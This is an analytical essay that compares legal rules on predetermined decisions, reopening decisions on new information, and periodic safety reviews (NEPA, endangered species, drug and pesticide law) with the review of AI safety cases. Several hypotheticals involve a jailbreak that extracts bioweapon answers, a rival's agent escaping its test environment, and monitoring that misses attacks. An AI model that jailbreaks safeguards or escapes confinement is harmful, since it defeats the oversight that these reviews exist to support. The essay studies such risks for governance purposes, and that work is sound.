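British public bodies must have "due regard" to how their policies affect people with certain protected characteristics, such as disability. Like NEPA, this duty governs only how they decide, so judges have had to say when public bodies must carry it out.

*R (Brown) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2008) arose from a plan to close about 2,500 post offices, on which many disabled people depended. Lord Justice Aikens set out principles that later courts have repeated. Decision-makers must know about the duty and fulfil it with an open mind, both before and while they consider the policy. They cannot satisfy it afterwards by arguing that the decision was consistent with it. They cannot delegate it, and it continues after the decision. Keeping a record is good practice, because without one it is harder to show that they considered the matter. The claim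 in *Brown* failed, so these principles do not make every large closure unlawful.

In *Bracking v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2013), the Court of Appeal applied these principles and quashed a minister's decision to close the Independent Living Fund, which helped roughly 19,000 severely disabled people to live in their own homes. Many people who responded to the government's consultation had described how badly the closure would affect them, but the papers that officials gave the minister did not convey how grave the effects were likely to be. The judges considered what the minister herself had known and taken into account, because her officials' knowledge was not enough. They also repeated an earlier judge's warning that an assessment must not be a "rearguard action" after a decision has been made.

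After the claimants won, the government looked at the effects again, this time properly informed, and announced in 2014 that it would still close the fund. The High Court upheld the new decision, and the fund closed in 2015.

*Bracking* is probably the most useful of these judgments for reviewers of safety cases. Staff can write an honest and timely assessment, but the executive who approves the launch may read only an optimistic summary. An outside reader given the full document would have no way of knowing that the executive hadn't read it.

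### Four tests of a settled decision

Between them, these courts looked for four kinds of evidence, though they were applying different laws and none set out a single checklist.

| Test | Sign that the decision was settled | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What had the decision-maker committed? | An unconditional promise, contract or construction that would be costly to undo | NOAA's 1996 agreement in *Metcalf* |
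| What could still change? | The assessment could alter details but not whether to go ahead | Later approvals confined within an earlier decision, as described in *Wells* |
| Who could refuse? | The person with that power had given it up or never saw the important findings | The minister in *Bracking* |
| What did the record show at the time? | The reasons appear only in later documents | The 2018 memorandum in *Regents* |

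Suppose an AI developer announces in April that it will release a model on June 11. Sixty companies sign contracts for it, and the developer will owe them $20 million in total if the model is late. The model's safety case and its review are both due on June 10.

The contracts commit the developer, but not necessarily irreversibly. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion could pay $20 million and wait, while the same payment might put a small company out of business. Some waiting customers may also leave for a competitor, although that loss is harder to measure. Making delivery conditional on the review, as NOAA could have done in its agreement, would help the developer a great deal.

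The date of the review limits what can change. If the testers finish on June 5 and find a fault that takes three weeks to fix, the developer must postpone the launch or release the model with the fault. It can probably still reduce the number of users or switch off a feature. It therefore matters whether anyone had prepared for a postponement, for instance by reserving computing time for more training in June.

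Suppose also that the head of safety can only advise, and that the chief executive, who announced the date, is the one who can stop the launch. The chief executive receives a two-page summary on the evening of June 10. This looks bad under *Bracking*, especially if the summary omits the testers' main objection. If a separate committee can stop the launch and has been reading test results since May, the late date of the final document matters much less.

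The last kind of evidence is the written record. Minutes from April that read "launch approved, safety case to follow" would come close to proving that the decision had already been made. If they instead listed three test results that would delay the launch and named the person who would decide, they would suggest that the decision was still open. If the developer writes down those conditions only in July, after a journalist asks about them, they are weak evidence of what anyone thought in June.

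In the worse scenario, the developer had already decided to release the model when its review ended, and the safety case could at most have changed the terms of release. In the better scenario, the decision was still open, even though the launch date and deadline were the same. A review that ends the day before a launch is therefore good reason to ask for the record, but it doesn't prove predetermination on its own.

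### The objection that every decision has momentum

In his dissent in *Metcalf*, Judge Kleinfeld argued that before writing its assessment, NOAA had obviously decided that it wanted to let the Makah hunt, because it would not otherwise have paid for such a long one. The documents came to 200 single-spaced pages, full of expensive expert opinion, and the whaling commission might well have refused the quota anyway. He compared the majority's rule to booking the hall and paying the band before the couple is engaged.

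Courts usually let decision-makers hold a preference but not commit to it in advance. The Ninth Circuit accepted that an agency may identify its preferred course before it finishes an impact statement, and that its officials need not be impartial. It contrasted NOAA's contract with a tentative logging schedule from an earlier case, which the Forest Service could still change. English courts similarly distinguish predisposition from predetermination. In *R (Lewis) v Redcar and Cleveland Borough Council* (2008), the Court of Appeal upheld a planning permission that councillors had granted shortly before an election, voting largely on party lines. The judges held that councillors may arrive with strong views as long as they haven't closed their minds.

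This answer works well when there is a contract or a half-built road, but less well when the pressure is informal. An executive who has promised investors a launch may find it nearly impossible to cancel, even without having signed a contract with a customer. Kleinfeld disagreed with the majority about when the commitment would become irreversible. In his view, that would happen only when the tribe needed no further approval to hunt. The agreement didn't entitle the tribe to kill any whales, and he thought NOAA could still have declined to issue the regulations the hunt required.

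His rule would suit a developer whose later reviews can stop a release. If a separate committee must approve release and sometimes refuses, starting a training run doesn't settle whether to sell the model. But the later approval has to cover the harm in question. A release review comes too late to prevent theft of the model's weights during training, so the developer commits itself to that risk when it begins training.

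Kleinfeld also wanted judges to read the assessment for errors and ignore its writers' motives. If courts punished agencies for recording a preference, he warned, officials would keep their preferences off the record and choose report-writers who already agreed with them. AI companies could certainly do the same, so a rule that relied only on incriminating minutes would catch mainly the careless ones. But reading the document for errors isn't enough either, because a biased writer can leave out a danger that the reader doesn't know to look for, as happened in the Nimrod's safety case. The majority dealt with this problem better when it ordered a second whaling assessment. Once the agency was shown to have committed itself too early, it had to prove that its new assessment was objective, and the judges advised it to expect scrutiny of every part of its record.

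## What new information obliges a decision-maker to look again

Even an honest, timely review can be out of date a year later. When someone finds a fact the reviewers didn't have, the people who relied on the review have to decide whether to return to it. They need a way to correct mistakes without reopening every decision whenever a new fact appears. Lawmakers and judges have set different thresholds for reopening a decision, and their rules often differ by only a few words.

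### The dam at Elk Creek

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989) concerned a dam that the Army Corps of Engineers was building in the basin of the Rogue River in Oregon, one of the country's best fishing rivers. The Corps finished its environmental impact statement in 1971 and a supplement in 1980. It predicted that the dam might at times warm the river by one or two degrees Fahrenheit and make it slightly cloudier, without any major effect on the number of fish. It decided to go ahead in 1982, and Congress provided the money in August 1985. Four Oregon groups sued two months later, relying on two documents that were newer than the supplement:

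- In February 1985 two biologists at the state's fish and wildlife department wrote an internal memorandum based on a draft study of another dam nearby, Lost Creek. They estimated that warming the river by one degree Celsius in January would cut the survival of young spring chinook salmon by 60 to 80 percent. They also suspected that Lost Creek had contributed to an epidemic in 1979, when an estimated 76 percent of fall chinook died before spawning.
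- In 1982 the federal Soil Conservation Service drew maps of the soil near the creek. One could read them as a sign that the dam would make the water cloudier than the Corps had predicted.

The Corps answered in a January 1986 report. By then, state scientists had lowered their estimate of the salmon losses to between 30 and 40 percent. The Corps calculated that the new dam would warm the river in only a few months of the year, by at most 0.6 degrees Celsius. No similar epidemic had followed the completion of a third dam in the area. Two independent experts hired by the Corps found significant faults in the draft study. The Corps didn't discuss the soil maps directly, but the justices thought its earlier studies, which sampled the water itself, gave it good reason to stand by its forecast.

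The Corps won unanimously. The justices held that an agency need not supplement its statement "every time new information comes to light", because it would always be waiting for an update that would soon be out of date. But the agency must keep paying attention to new information after it approves a project. It must write a supplement if major federal action is still to come and the new information shows that this action will affect the environment "in a significant manner or to a significant extent not already considered".

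Agencies must therefore examine apparently new information, but they must write a new supplement only if that information is in fact new, accurate and significant. The Corps had to take a "hard look" at both documents, whatever it concluded about them. The justices had little doubt that it would also have had to write a new supplement if everything in the two documents had been both new and accurate.

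The Corps received the memorandum only after the groups sued, and its report, written three months after the lawsuit began, explained the decision it was making then, that no supplement was necessary. The report was therefore not a post hoc rationalization of the 1982 decision to approve the dam, although its timing makes it look like one. The Corps was still judging evidence against its own project. Under *Marsh*, an agency may rely on the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts when specialists disagree, provided that a court can see it reached a reasoned decision. An AI developer that assesses new evidence about its own model usually has the same freedom without a court to check its reasoning.

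The justices also discounted the memorandum because the biologists who wrote it had not promptly told the Corps about their concerns. This is a poor reason, since people can keep quiet about serious concerns. The biologists were writing to argue that their department should reconsider its neutral position on the dam. Employees of an AI company who doubt a launch that their managers support could easily be in the same position.

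Other courts have worded the test differently; in 2004 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., required a supplement only where new information gives "a seriously different picture of the environmental landscape", according to the summary in *NEPA Cases 2004*. The duty to supplement now has less support, because the justices in *Marsh* relied partly on Council on Environmental Quality rules that the council has since withdrawn. But they derived the duty first from the statute's purpose, which is to keep agencies from acting on incomplete information and regretting it too late, so the duty probably survives.

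### When the decision is finished

The Supreme Court decided a later case, *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance*, on the requirement that some action remain to be taken. An environmental group argued that because people were driving more off-road vehicles on federal land in Utah, the Bureau of Land Management had to take a hard look at whether to supplement the environmental review of its land use plan. The U.S. Supreme Court (2004) disagreed. The dam in *Marsh* was unfinished, so the Corps still had something to decide. The bureau's action was approving the plan, and "that action is completed when the plan is approved". The bureau would have to do further analysis only if it amended or revised the plan.

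This works for a one-time decision but less well for a land use plan, which the same opinion describes as guiding and constraining what the bureau does for years afterwards. The plan can remain in force after the facts in its review have changed. If a court treated the release of an AI model the same way, the action would be complete on launch day, and no later discovery would oblige the developer to look again, even though it was still running the model on its own servers.

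The rules on endangered species avoid this problem. A federal agency whose action may adversely affect a protected species must first consult one of two wildlife agencies, which gives a written opinion on the danger. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Consultation Procedures* then requires a new consultation in four situations:

- The project harms more animals than the opinion allowed for.
- New information reveals effects that may touch the species "in a manner or to an extent not previously considered".
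- The agency changes the project in a way that causes an effect the opinion didn't consider.
- The government lists a new species, or designates new critical habitat, that the project may affect.

The second of these is very close to the test in *Marsh* but leaves out the word "significant", so a smaller discovery is enough. The first needs almost no judgment. If an opinion allows for the loss of five animals, the loss of a sixth triggers the duty to look again.

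All four apply only where the agency has kept, or the law gives it, "discretionary Federal involvement or control over the action". An agency can keep that control years after making its decision, as the Ninth Circuit's *Cottonwood Environmental Law Center v. United States Forest Service* (2015) shows. In March 2007 the Forest Service adopted guidelines to protect the Canada lynx in 18 national forests. The Fish and Wildlife Service advised that the guidelines would not endanger the lynx. It noted that they could not affect critical habitat, because there was none on the federal land they covered.

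Four months later the Fish and Wildlife Service announced that a senior official had improperly influenced its map of that habitat. It redrew the map, and in 2009 the protected area grew from 1,841 square miles to 39,000, including parts of eleven national forests. The Forest Service refused to consult again. It cited the Utah case and argued that it had completed its action in 2007.

The judges held that the duty to consult again "does not terminate when the underlying action is complete". They asked whether the Forest Service still controlled its forest plans. It clearly did, and had even voluntarily reopened consultation for some forests. They accepted that the duty has a limit, because consultation would be pointless if an agency had no power left to help the species. For example, an agency that has granted a permit and kept no authority over it doesn't have to consult again.

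The Forest Service also argued that it consulted separately on each logging or thinning project, so nothing would be missed. But the opinion on one project, near Bozeman in Montana, relied heavily on the 2007 guidelines and the 2007 opinion. The Fish and Wildlife Service had approved the project because it complied with guidelines that nobody had reassessed. An AI developer could make the same mistake by carefully reviewing each new product built on a model without rechecking the model's original safety case.

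### What Congress did about the lynx

The Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had reached the opposite result in a 2007 case that was also about the lynx. *Legal and Practical Implications of the Ninth Circuit's Cottonwood Environmental Law Center* (Ward, Sheikh and Hoover, 2022), written for Congress, explains how the two rulings left the Forest Service with different duties in different states. The Supreme Court declined to hear the *Cottonwood* case in 2016. The Forest Service later reopened consultation on the lynx guidelines, as the Ninth Circuit (2018) recorded in another case.

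Under a law Congress passed in 2018, the Forest Service generally need not consult again on an existing forest plan merely because the government lists a new species or designates new habitat. The exemption ends once the plan is more than 15 years old and five years have passed since the listing or designation, or since the law was enacted, whichever is later. If the Forest Service adopted a plan in 2005 and the government listed a species there in 2024, the exemption would end in 2029. Congress left the other three triggers for renewed consultation in place, including the one for new information. In 2021 the wildlife agencies proposed exempting plans from that trigger too, but the regulation in force in August 2026 contained no such exemption.

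There is little evidence for the claim by opponents of *Cottonwood* that reopening whole plans duplicates the work on individual projects and delays them. The Forest Service estimated that consulting again about the lynx had taken nearly 500 staff days, roughly two people's work for a year, and cost $246,555. Ward and colleagues point out that the agency gave them nothing to compare this with. They also found no noticeable difference in timber sales and harvests from 2015 to 2021 between forests covered by the ruling and others, though they did not do a full statistical analysis.

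Congress may still go further by passing the Fix Our Forests Act, which would repeal the *Cottonwood* decision, according to Breakthrough Journal's *Two Permitting Bills Are Better Than One for America's Forests*, which supports the bill. It had passed the House and was awaiting a final Senate vote in September 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported in *With support from loggers and (some) environmentalists, Congress unites* (2026). Anyone who drafts a duty to reopen should expect similar pressure. A trigger that applies to a broad plan can hold up everything that depends on the plan, which makes it both useful and likely to be opposed.

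### Old data and new analysis

Drug regulators often learn about a danger from numbers they already had. Suppose a company runs five trials of equal size, and in each one 6 patients on the drug and 3 on a placebo have heart attacks. No single trial shows much. The combined count is 30 against 15, which is much harder to put down to chance and gives regulators a reason to worry, even though none of the data is new.

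The US federal statute on drug safety defines "new safety information" to include information about a serious risk that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has become aware of since it approved the drug. This information may come from "a new analysis of existing information". If the FDA decides that it belongs on the drug's label, the agency must promptly notify the company, which then has 30 days to propose a change or explain why none is necessary.

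A second definition, in FDA regulations (21 CFR 314.3), helps determine when a company may strengthen a warning without waiting for permission. "Newly acquired information" includes new analyses of data the company has already submitted, if they reveal "risks of a different type or greater severity or frequency" than its earlier submissions did. This is more precise than "significant" because a reader can compare the new risk with the one in the old submission and check whether it is different, worse or more common.

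In *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), more than 500 patients who had taken the osteoporosis drug Fosamax said Merck should have warned them about an unusual kind of thigh fracture. Merck replied that federal law had prevented it from adding a warning because the FDA had rejected the one it proposed. The Supreme Court held that a company making this defense must show that it "fully informed the FDA of the justifications for the warning" and that the FDA then told the company it would not approve one. Similarly, an AI developer shouldn't be able to dismiss a finding by saying its safety committee has already considered the issue, unless the committee saw the evidence that makes the finding serious.

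### A premise that fails, and a decision not yet signed

*American Horse Protection Association v. Lyng* (1987) is closer to the logic of a safety case. Some trainers deliberately hurt show horses' legs to make the horses step higher. Congress had acted against the practice, but the Department of Agriculture's rules still let trainers put chains of up to ten ounces on the legs. A study at Auburn University then found that ten-ounce chains caused injuries, and the association asked the department to change the rules. The department refused, with very little explanation.

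Courts almost never overturn an agency's refusal to write new rules. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., recognized an exception for cases where a "significant factual predicate" of the earlier decision, meaning an important fact the agency relied on, no longer holds. It ordered the department either to explain its refusal properly or to begin work on new rules. The department had to address the study, but the court did not require it to adopt a particular rule.

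English planning law deals with facts that arrive after approval in principle but before the formal decision. In *R (Kides) v South Cambridgeshire District Council* (2002), councillors had resolved to approve a housing development once the developers signed a legal agreement. The agreement took years, and government planning policy changed in the meantime. The Court of Appeal held that the council's duty to consider everything material lasted until it issued the formal permission. A fact is material if it would "tip the balance to some extent, one way or the other", even if it would not settle the matter.

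The court also advised that if something new has come up, the official who signs the permission can safely do so only if the councillors know about it, have considered it with this application in mind, and would reach the same decision again. The judges stressed that it is not enough that they might. Many AI launches probably have a similar gap between executives approving a release and someone turning it on. If a bad test result arrives in that gap, the engineer in charge of the launch should not have to guess what the executives would think of it.

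| Source of the duty | Words that describe the trigger | What must remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental review, after *Marsh* | "in a significant manner or to a significant extent not already considered" | Major federal action still to come |
| Endangered species regulation | "in a manner or to an extent not previously considered" | The agency's discretionary involvement or control |
| Drug statute | "a new analysis of existing information" may reveal the serious risk | The label or the conditions on the drug's use |
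| FDA regulation | "risks of a different type or greater severity or frequency" | The label |
| *Lyng* | Loss of a "significant factual predicate" | The agency's power to change its rule |
| *Kides* | "tip the balance to some extent, one way or the other" | The formal decision |

### Three separate questions

When a manager says that a finding "isn't significant", they may mean that the company already knew about it, that it doesn't change the risk, or that it is too late to do anything. Each claim needs different evidence. The legal tests above tend to combine them, but a reviewer can assess each one separately.

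Whether information is new depends on what it is compared with. Under the FDA's regulation, it is compared with what the company has already submitted, and under *Marsh*, with what the agency has already considered. Suppose nobody noticed a warning sign on page 400 of the submitted test results. Under the FDA's wording, it isn't new until someone analyzes it again. Under *Marsh*, it could count as new because the reviewers had not really considered it. The *Marsh* comparison is better for safety cases because a company can easily give its reviewers more material than they can read.

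Environmental and drug law mostly judge whether new information is material by the size of the harm. In *Lyng*, the court asked whether the decision had lost something it rested on. Suppose a developer's safety case relies on a system that monitors the model's actions, and staff discover that the system was off for three days but find no sign that anything went wrong. Judged by harm, this is a minor matter, but the case has lost one of its premises, and the people who relied on it need to know whether the system could fail again. The *Lyng* test is easy to apply to a safety case because the case lists its own premises. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs already use a similar test, under which a problem that could invalidate the safety case is enough to trigger a pause. The premise must be important, or a wrong date in an appendix would be enough to reopen the case.

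The courts reached different answers in the Utah case and *Cottonwood* because the first court asked whether the action was finished and the second asked whether the agency still had control. Control is the better test for anything that keeps operating after its approval. But it gives decision-makers a reason to give up control, because an agency that reserves no power over a permit has no duty to consult again. The remedy is to require decision-makers to keep some control, for instance by writing a right to suspend service into customers' contracts.

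### Four findings about a model

These questions can be tried on four invented findings. In each, a developer has released a model with a safety case, and the finding arrives a few months later. (Whether anyone had a duty to go looking for it is a separate matter, as is whether the model should stay in use during the review.)

Suppose a researcher finds a stronger jailbreak after a model is released. The best jailbreak testers found before release got harmful answers to 2 out of 50 requests about biological weapons, and the new one works on 31. This is clearly new information, but whether it is material depends on the argument in the safety case. If the developer argued that safeguards stop the model from helping, the argument has failed. If it argued that the model knows too little biology to help anyone, the 31 answers may be useless. Reviewers could check them and, if they are useless,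 record the result and leave the case unchanged. The developer might also have predicted that people would find new jailbreaks and promised to block each one within two days. The case would then already account for this jailbreak, and would be reopened if the jailbreak still worked on the third day. Because the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can add a filter, restrict access or withdraw the model.

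The second is a better test of an old capability. In the earlier hacking example, the model scored 11 out of 50, below the apprentices' 20. Suppose an evaluator rereads the logs and finds that a faulty server cut short 14 of the failed attempts. The team reruns those 14 and the model solves 10, which raises its score to 21. Under the drug definitions this counts as new, even though the model is the same. It is also material, because the corrected score is above the apprentices'. A corrected score of 13 would have deserved a careful review and a note in the file. As with the jailbreak, the developer can still restrict the model.

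The third is an incident at a rival company, whose agent has escaped from a test environment. The incident is new to everyone, but it concerns a different model. The biologists in *Marsh* had the same problem when they used evidence from one dam to argue about another. If the agent escaped through a flaw in software that both companies use, the flaw casts immediate doubt on the developer's own argument about confinement. If it used a password that the rival's staff had left in a public file, the developer may only need to search for its own exposed passwords. The Corps set a good example by calculating how much its own dam would warm the river, rather than just saying that the two dams were different. A developer could likewise run its own model through the rival's scenario and show the result to anyone who doubted its conclusion.

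The fourth concerns a model whose weights are already public. The developer removed dangerous biological knowledge before publishing them, and researchers have now restored most of it with a few hundred dollars of extra training. The finding is new, and it invalidates the argument for publishing. But thousands of people have copies, and the developer can't take them back. By the reasoning in the Utah case, publication is a completed action and there is nothing left to review. Under *Cottonwood*, one would ask what the developer still controls. It may offer the same model through its own website, or be a month away from publishing a larger one that it made safe by the same method. It can also warn governments and the companies that host copies.

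## Reviews at fixed intervals and duties to look for evidence

The developer learned of each of those four findings because someone had tested a model, reread old logs or reported an incident. Otherwise, the developer would have had no duty to reopen the safety case, and the model would have stayed in use based on a faulty argument. Lawmakers have tried to prevent this by making companies review a safety case by a fixed date, whether or not anything seems wrong, and by making them gather evidence about their products and hand over what they find.

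### Reviews on a fixed date

| What is under review | Longest interval | What the reviewers compare | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants in Britain | Usually 10 years | The safety case with current standards for new plants | The operator fixes each shortfall or justifies leaving it |
| Nuclear plants in the EU | 10 years | The plant with its design basis, recent research and newer international standards | Improvements; the regulator can suspend or revoke the license |
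| Offshore platforms in Britain | 5 years | The safety case's assumptions with the platform as it now is, and with newer industry standards | The operator revises the case; the regulator may inspect and enforce |
| Major chemical sites in the EU | 5 years | The safety report with new facts and technical knowledge | The operator updates the report; the regulator can close the site |
| Pesticides in the US | 15 years | The pesticide with the legal standard, using current science | New restrictions, or the loss of some or all permitted uses |

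A reactor built in the 1980s may still match its original safety case but fall well short of what engineers now expect. According to *LC 15*, an inspection guide from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the British review therefore measures an old plant against the standards for a new one. The operator works out how much risk each shortfall adds and starts with those that add the most. It fixes what it reasonably can, to a timetable, and explains in writing why it is leaving the rest. It must also look ahead to the end of the plant's life and identify the parts that are wearing out.

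The EU (2014) makes a similar compromise in its nuclear safety directive. Plants first licensed for construction after August 14, 2014 must be designed to avoid large radioactive releases. Operators of older plants use the same goal as a reference when deciding which improvements are reasonably practicable, so a rise in standards doesn't automatically close those plants.

A bad finding often leads to tighter conditions. Nuclear Engineering International reports that one British operator revised a safety case because the graphite in a reactor core was cracking with age. The new version set new operating limits, and the regulator's acceptance depended on a revised plan for inspecting and monitoring the core.

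*The Offshore Thorough Review Process And Summaries Inspection Guide* (2019), from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, says that an offshore review should return to the basic assumptions of the safety case. Reviewers look for changes in, for example, the wells, the pipelines and the number of people on board, and they consult the workforce. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), the operator then has 28 days to send the regulator a summary. The original safety case needs the regulator's acceptance, but for later reviews the regulator only acknowledges the summary and considers whether to inspect. It does not accept or assess the reviews themselves. The five-year review therefore gets much less of the outside challenge that Wilkinson relied on to counter confirmation bias.

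HSE also uses these reviews to collect data that no single operator has. Operators report how much equipment containing oil and gas they run, so HSE can publish leak rates as well as leak counts. Twelve leaks from 1,000 valves is a far worse record than 12 from 100,000. Reports of AI agents escaping their test environments likewise mean little unless we know how many agents ran and for how long.

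The Seveso III Directive, which the EU (2012) adopted for sites holding large quantities of dangerous chemicals, requires the operator to review its safety report every five years and after any major accident at the site. The operator must also review it, on its own initiative or at the regulator's request, when new facts or technical knowledge, including lessons from near misses, justify doing so. This wording leaves some doubt about whether the operator must act on new facts if the regulator makes no request. The British version, *Review of safety reports*, is firmer and requires a review whenever new facts justify one. The EU rules oblige the authorities to prohibit use of the site if the operator's precautions are "seriously deficient".

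### Fifteen years, and then some

The American pesticide program shows what can happen to a fixed deadline when the reviewer has too much to do. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Registration Review Procedures* (2006) require the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to assess what has changed since its last decision on a pesticide, including the law, the data and the methods for estimating risk. EPA then decides whether the pesticide still meets the legal standard. EPA's *Registration Review Process* explains that this standard weighs risks against benefits, except for residues in food, where only the risk counts. A pesticide that fails may get a more restrictive label. EPA's *Pesticides; Procedural Regulations for Registration Review* (2006) notes that the agency can also cancel the registration, but only through a separate procedure.

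The first deadline, for 726 groups of older pesticides, was October 1, 2022. EPA's *Pesticide Registration Review Deadline* (2022) reports that, days before the deadline, the agency had made final decisions on 151 groups and interim decisions on another 431. In 140 of those 582 decisions, or about 24 percent, some or all uses of the pesticide were cancelled. Companies sometimes give up a use because it isn't worth defending, so not every cancellation means EPA found a danger. Even so, reviews that lead to cancellations this often are worth doing.

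Congress moved the deadline to October 2026, and EPA missed it again. Few of the roughly 800 reviews then due were complete, according to National Law Review's *EPA Announces the Availability of the Final 4-CPA Registration Review Decision* (2026). A farm bill proposed in 2026 would extend the deadline to 2031, and thirty organizations wrote to Congress to object, according to Center for Biological Diversity's *Opposition Grows to Farm Bill Provision That Postpones Overdue Pesticide Safety Reviews* (2026). The delays are partly due to a lack of money. EPA's *FY25 PRIA Annual Report* (2026) states that the agency's timetable depends on Congress providing $166 million a year, but in 2025 Congress provided about $138 million.

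The reviews EPA has not finished are probably harder than the ones it has. Three days before the 2026 deadline, it finished a review of a chemical used indoors to grow mung bean sprouts and found no risks of concern. EPA attributes the delays partly to the scientific complexity of the remaining pesticides. The pesticides that most need a second look may therefore wait longest for one, and they stay on the market in the meantime.

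### Why a firm may prefer not to know

A duty to report or to reopen a safety case usually covers only what a firm knows, which gives the firm a reason not to look for faults. Suppose a test has a one in ten chance of revealing a fault, and reporting the fault would cost the firm $50 million in sales. If the firm always reports what it finds, running the test has an expected cost of $5 million in lost sales, plus the price of the test. The firm can avoid both costs by not running the test, because it would then have nothing to report.

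Heavier fines for concealment can make this worse. Suppose regulators catch one in ten firms that hide a fault. With a $20 million fine, hiding a fault costs $2 million on average, so a cynical firm would run the test, hide a bad result and perhaps repair the fault quietly. A $1 billion fine raises that average to $100 million, and the same firm would report the fault. But the expected cost of running the test also rises, from $200,000 to $5 million, so the firm may decide not to run it. The fine still discourages firms that run the test from hiding bad results, but it needs to be paired with a duty to test.

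Firms have reasons to look for evidence that their products are unsafe. An accident can ruin them, customers can sue, and engineers generally want to know what is wrong with the thing they built. These reasons are weakest when the harm falls on outsiders or would be hard to trace to the product. If a model helped someone plan an attack, for example, the harm might be hard to trace to the model.

Requiring a safety case before approval gives a developer a reason to test its model, because it can't get permission otherwise. Once it has permission, it benefits if no new evidence of risk emerges. A periodic review can restore the incentive to test, but only if the developer must make the case again to keep its permission. A pesticide keeps its registration even when EPA's review is late, so its maker has little reason to hurry.

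### Making firms look

Drug regulators expect clinical trials to miss some side effects. If 3,000 people take a drug in trials, a side effect that occurs in one person in 10,000 has about a 74 percent chance of never appearing. If two million people then take the drug, about 200 of them will have that side effect. Since 2007 the FDA has been able to order a company to run further studies after approval when there is reason to suspect a serious risk. Companies must also review reports of harm from any source, including foreign sources and the scientific literature, and report serious, unexpected reactions to the FDA within 15 days.

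American drug companies also send the FDA a periodic safety report every quarter for three years after approval and then once a year. The usual European schedule is every six months for the first two years on sale, once a year for the next two, and every three years after that. The reports are due even when the company has learned nothing alarming. This requirement is a simple and effective way to keep companies from remaining ignorant of problems, because a regulator can easily spot a missing report even though it can't see when a company has failed to look.

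After a pesticide is registered, section 6(a)(2) of the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act requires its maker to submit any further factual information it has about unreasonable adverse effects. Under EPA's rules, this includes findings whose importance the company missed but reasonably should have seen. Section 6(a)(2) doesn't require anyone to run a study, but EPA can issue a "data call-in", an order to produce data, whenever it believes a review needs them. EPA also opens a public file on each pesticide, can list the information it lacks, and gives anyone at least 60 days to send evidence. This allows submissions from outside scientists, who don't share the company's reasons to avoid learning about harms. The system is slow, though, and EPA listed late data from companies among its reasons for missing the 2022 deadline.

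The Toxic Substances Control Act, which covers most other industrial chemicals, requires a company to inform EPA immediately when it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk. EPA's guidance treats the company as having the information once any employee able to appreciate its significance has it, so executives can't protect the company by arranging not to hear bad news. The court in *Bracking*, by contrast, refused to credit a minister with what only her officials knew. In both cases the organization bears the consequences if its staff don't pass a warning upward.

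The duty is hard to enforce when the only evidence is in the company's own files. EPA alleged that DuPont had known since 1981 that PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, could pass from a pregnant worker to her fetus, and had not reported it. In 2005, more than twenty years later, DuPont settled that and related claims for $16.5 million without admitting liability.

Of the four, European data protection law does the least to ensure that organizations notice changes in risk. An organization that plans a risky use of personal data must first assess its impact. Article 35(11) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) then requires a review, where necessary, at least when the risk changes, but an organization that doesn't monitor the risk won't notice the change. The regulation also requires regular tests of security measures, which may reveal new risks, but it sets no date for reviewing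 the whole assessment.

An AI developer that has never tested whether its model can help a novice make a pathogen can truthfully report that it knows of no such danger, much as a pesticide maker can before a data call-in.

### How often to review an AI model

The review intervals for nuclear plants and pesticides are far too long for frontier models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that models stay at the top of the group's capabilities index for a median of about seven weeks. At that pace, more than 70 models would lead in turn during one ten-year nuclear interval, and three or four during the six-month interval in the EU's Code of Practice.

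However, a safety case goes out of date when people build better tools for the model, find new jailbreaks or put it to new uses, and a rival overtaking the model doesn't in itself make it more dangerous. A sensible review interval depends on how quickly such changes use up the margin in the case. In the earlier hacking example, the model solved 11 of 50 challenges and the apprentices solved 20, which left a margin of 9. If better scaffolding adds 1.5 challenges a month, the margin will last six months. A review after three months would leave time to act, and the argument would still hold then even if progress had been nearly twice as fast as expected. A model that started at 17 would use up its margin in two months. Two models from the same company may therefore need different intervals, and each safety case should state its own.

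Choosing what to compare is harder for AI than in the nuclear industry, which has recognized standards for new plants. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a survey that leaves out monitoring and review, attributes a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" in AI to how quickly the technology changes. A developer could still borrow the nuclear method by comparing an old model's safeguards with those on its newest one. If the new model's monitoring catches attacks that the old model's monitoring misses, the developer would have to upgrade the old monitoring or explain why it doesn't need to.

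Developers once planned to set their intervals partly by computing power. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to allow for better fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's early framework called for tests after every doubling. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress. If a training run increased effective compute 64-fold, the compute rules would call for six tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind, however long the run took. A three-month calendar rule might require none during a ten-week run.

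A compute interval alone can't trigger a review after training ends, because the compute used to train a model stays the same even when someone builds better scaffolding for it. This is a good reason to pair the interval with dates, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind did. Effective compute is also difficult to measure, because a company has to estimate how much its better algorithms contribute, and the same amount of compute can produce very different abilities in pretraining and in reinforcement learning.

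In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold threshold but lengthened the other interval to six months' worth of improvements. Anthropic's Risk Reports and OpenAI's stage-by-stage reviews have since in effect replaced a number with a mixture of dates, stages and the companies' own judgment. The number was crude, but an auditor could have checked it. Outsiders can verify dates even more easily, but it is much harder to show that a company has misjudged whether a new model is "significantly" more capable.

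A short interval is only useful if staff can keep to it. A company with six models in service would have to write 24 reports a year if it produced something like Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 for each model every quarter. It would soon have a backlog like EPA's or start signing off reviews nobody had time to do properly. The nuclear industry avoids this by reviewing in tiers. ONR expects shorter, more frequent reviews to feed into the one done every ten years, with an extra review after an incident. An AI developer could rework the whole argument every six months and check every month that its main premises still hold, for instance that the monitoring is running and the model still refuses dangerous requests at the expected rate.

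The drug schedules suggest making the checks most frequent just after release, when the number of users is growing fastest and each week of use may reveal something the tests missed. Drug regulators can let the intervals grow to three years because a pill doesn't change after approval, but an old model can become more capable whenever someone builds a better tool for it.

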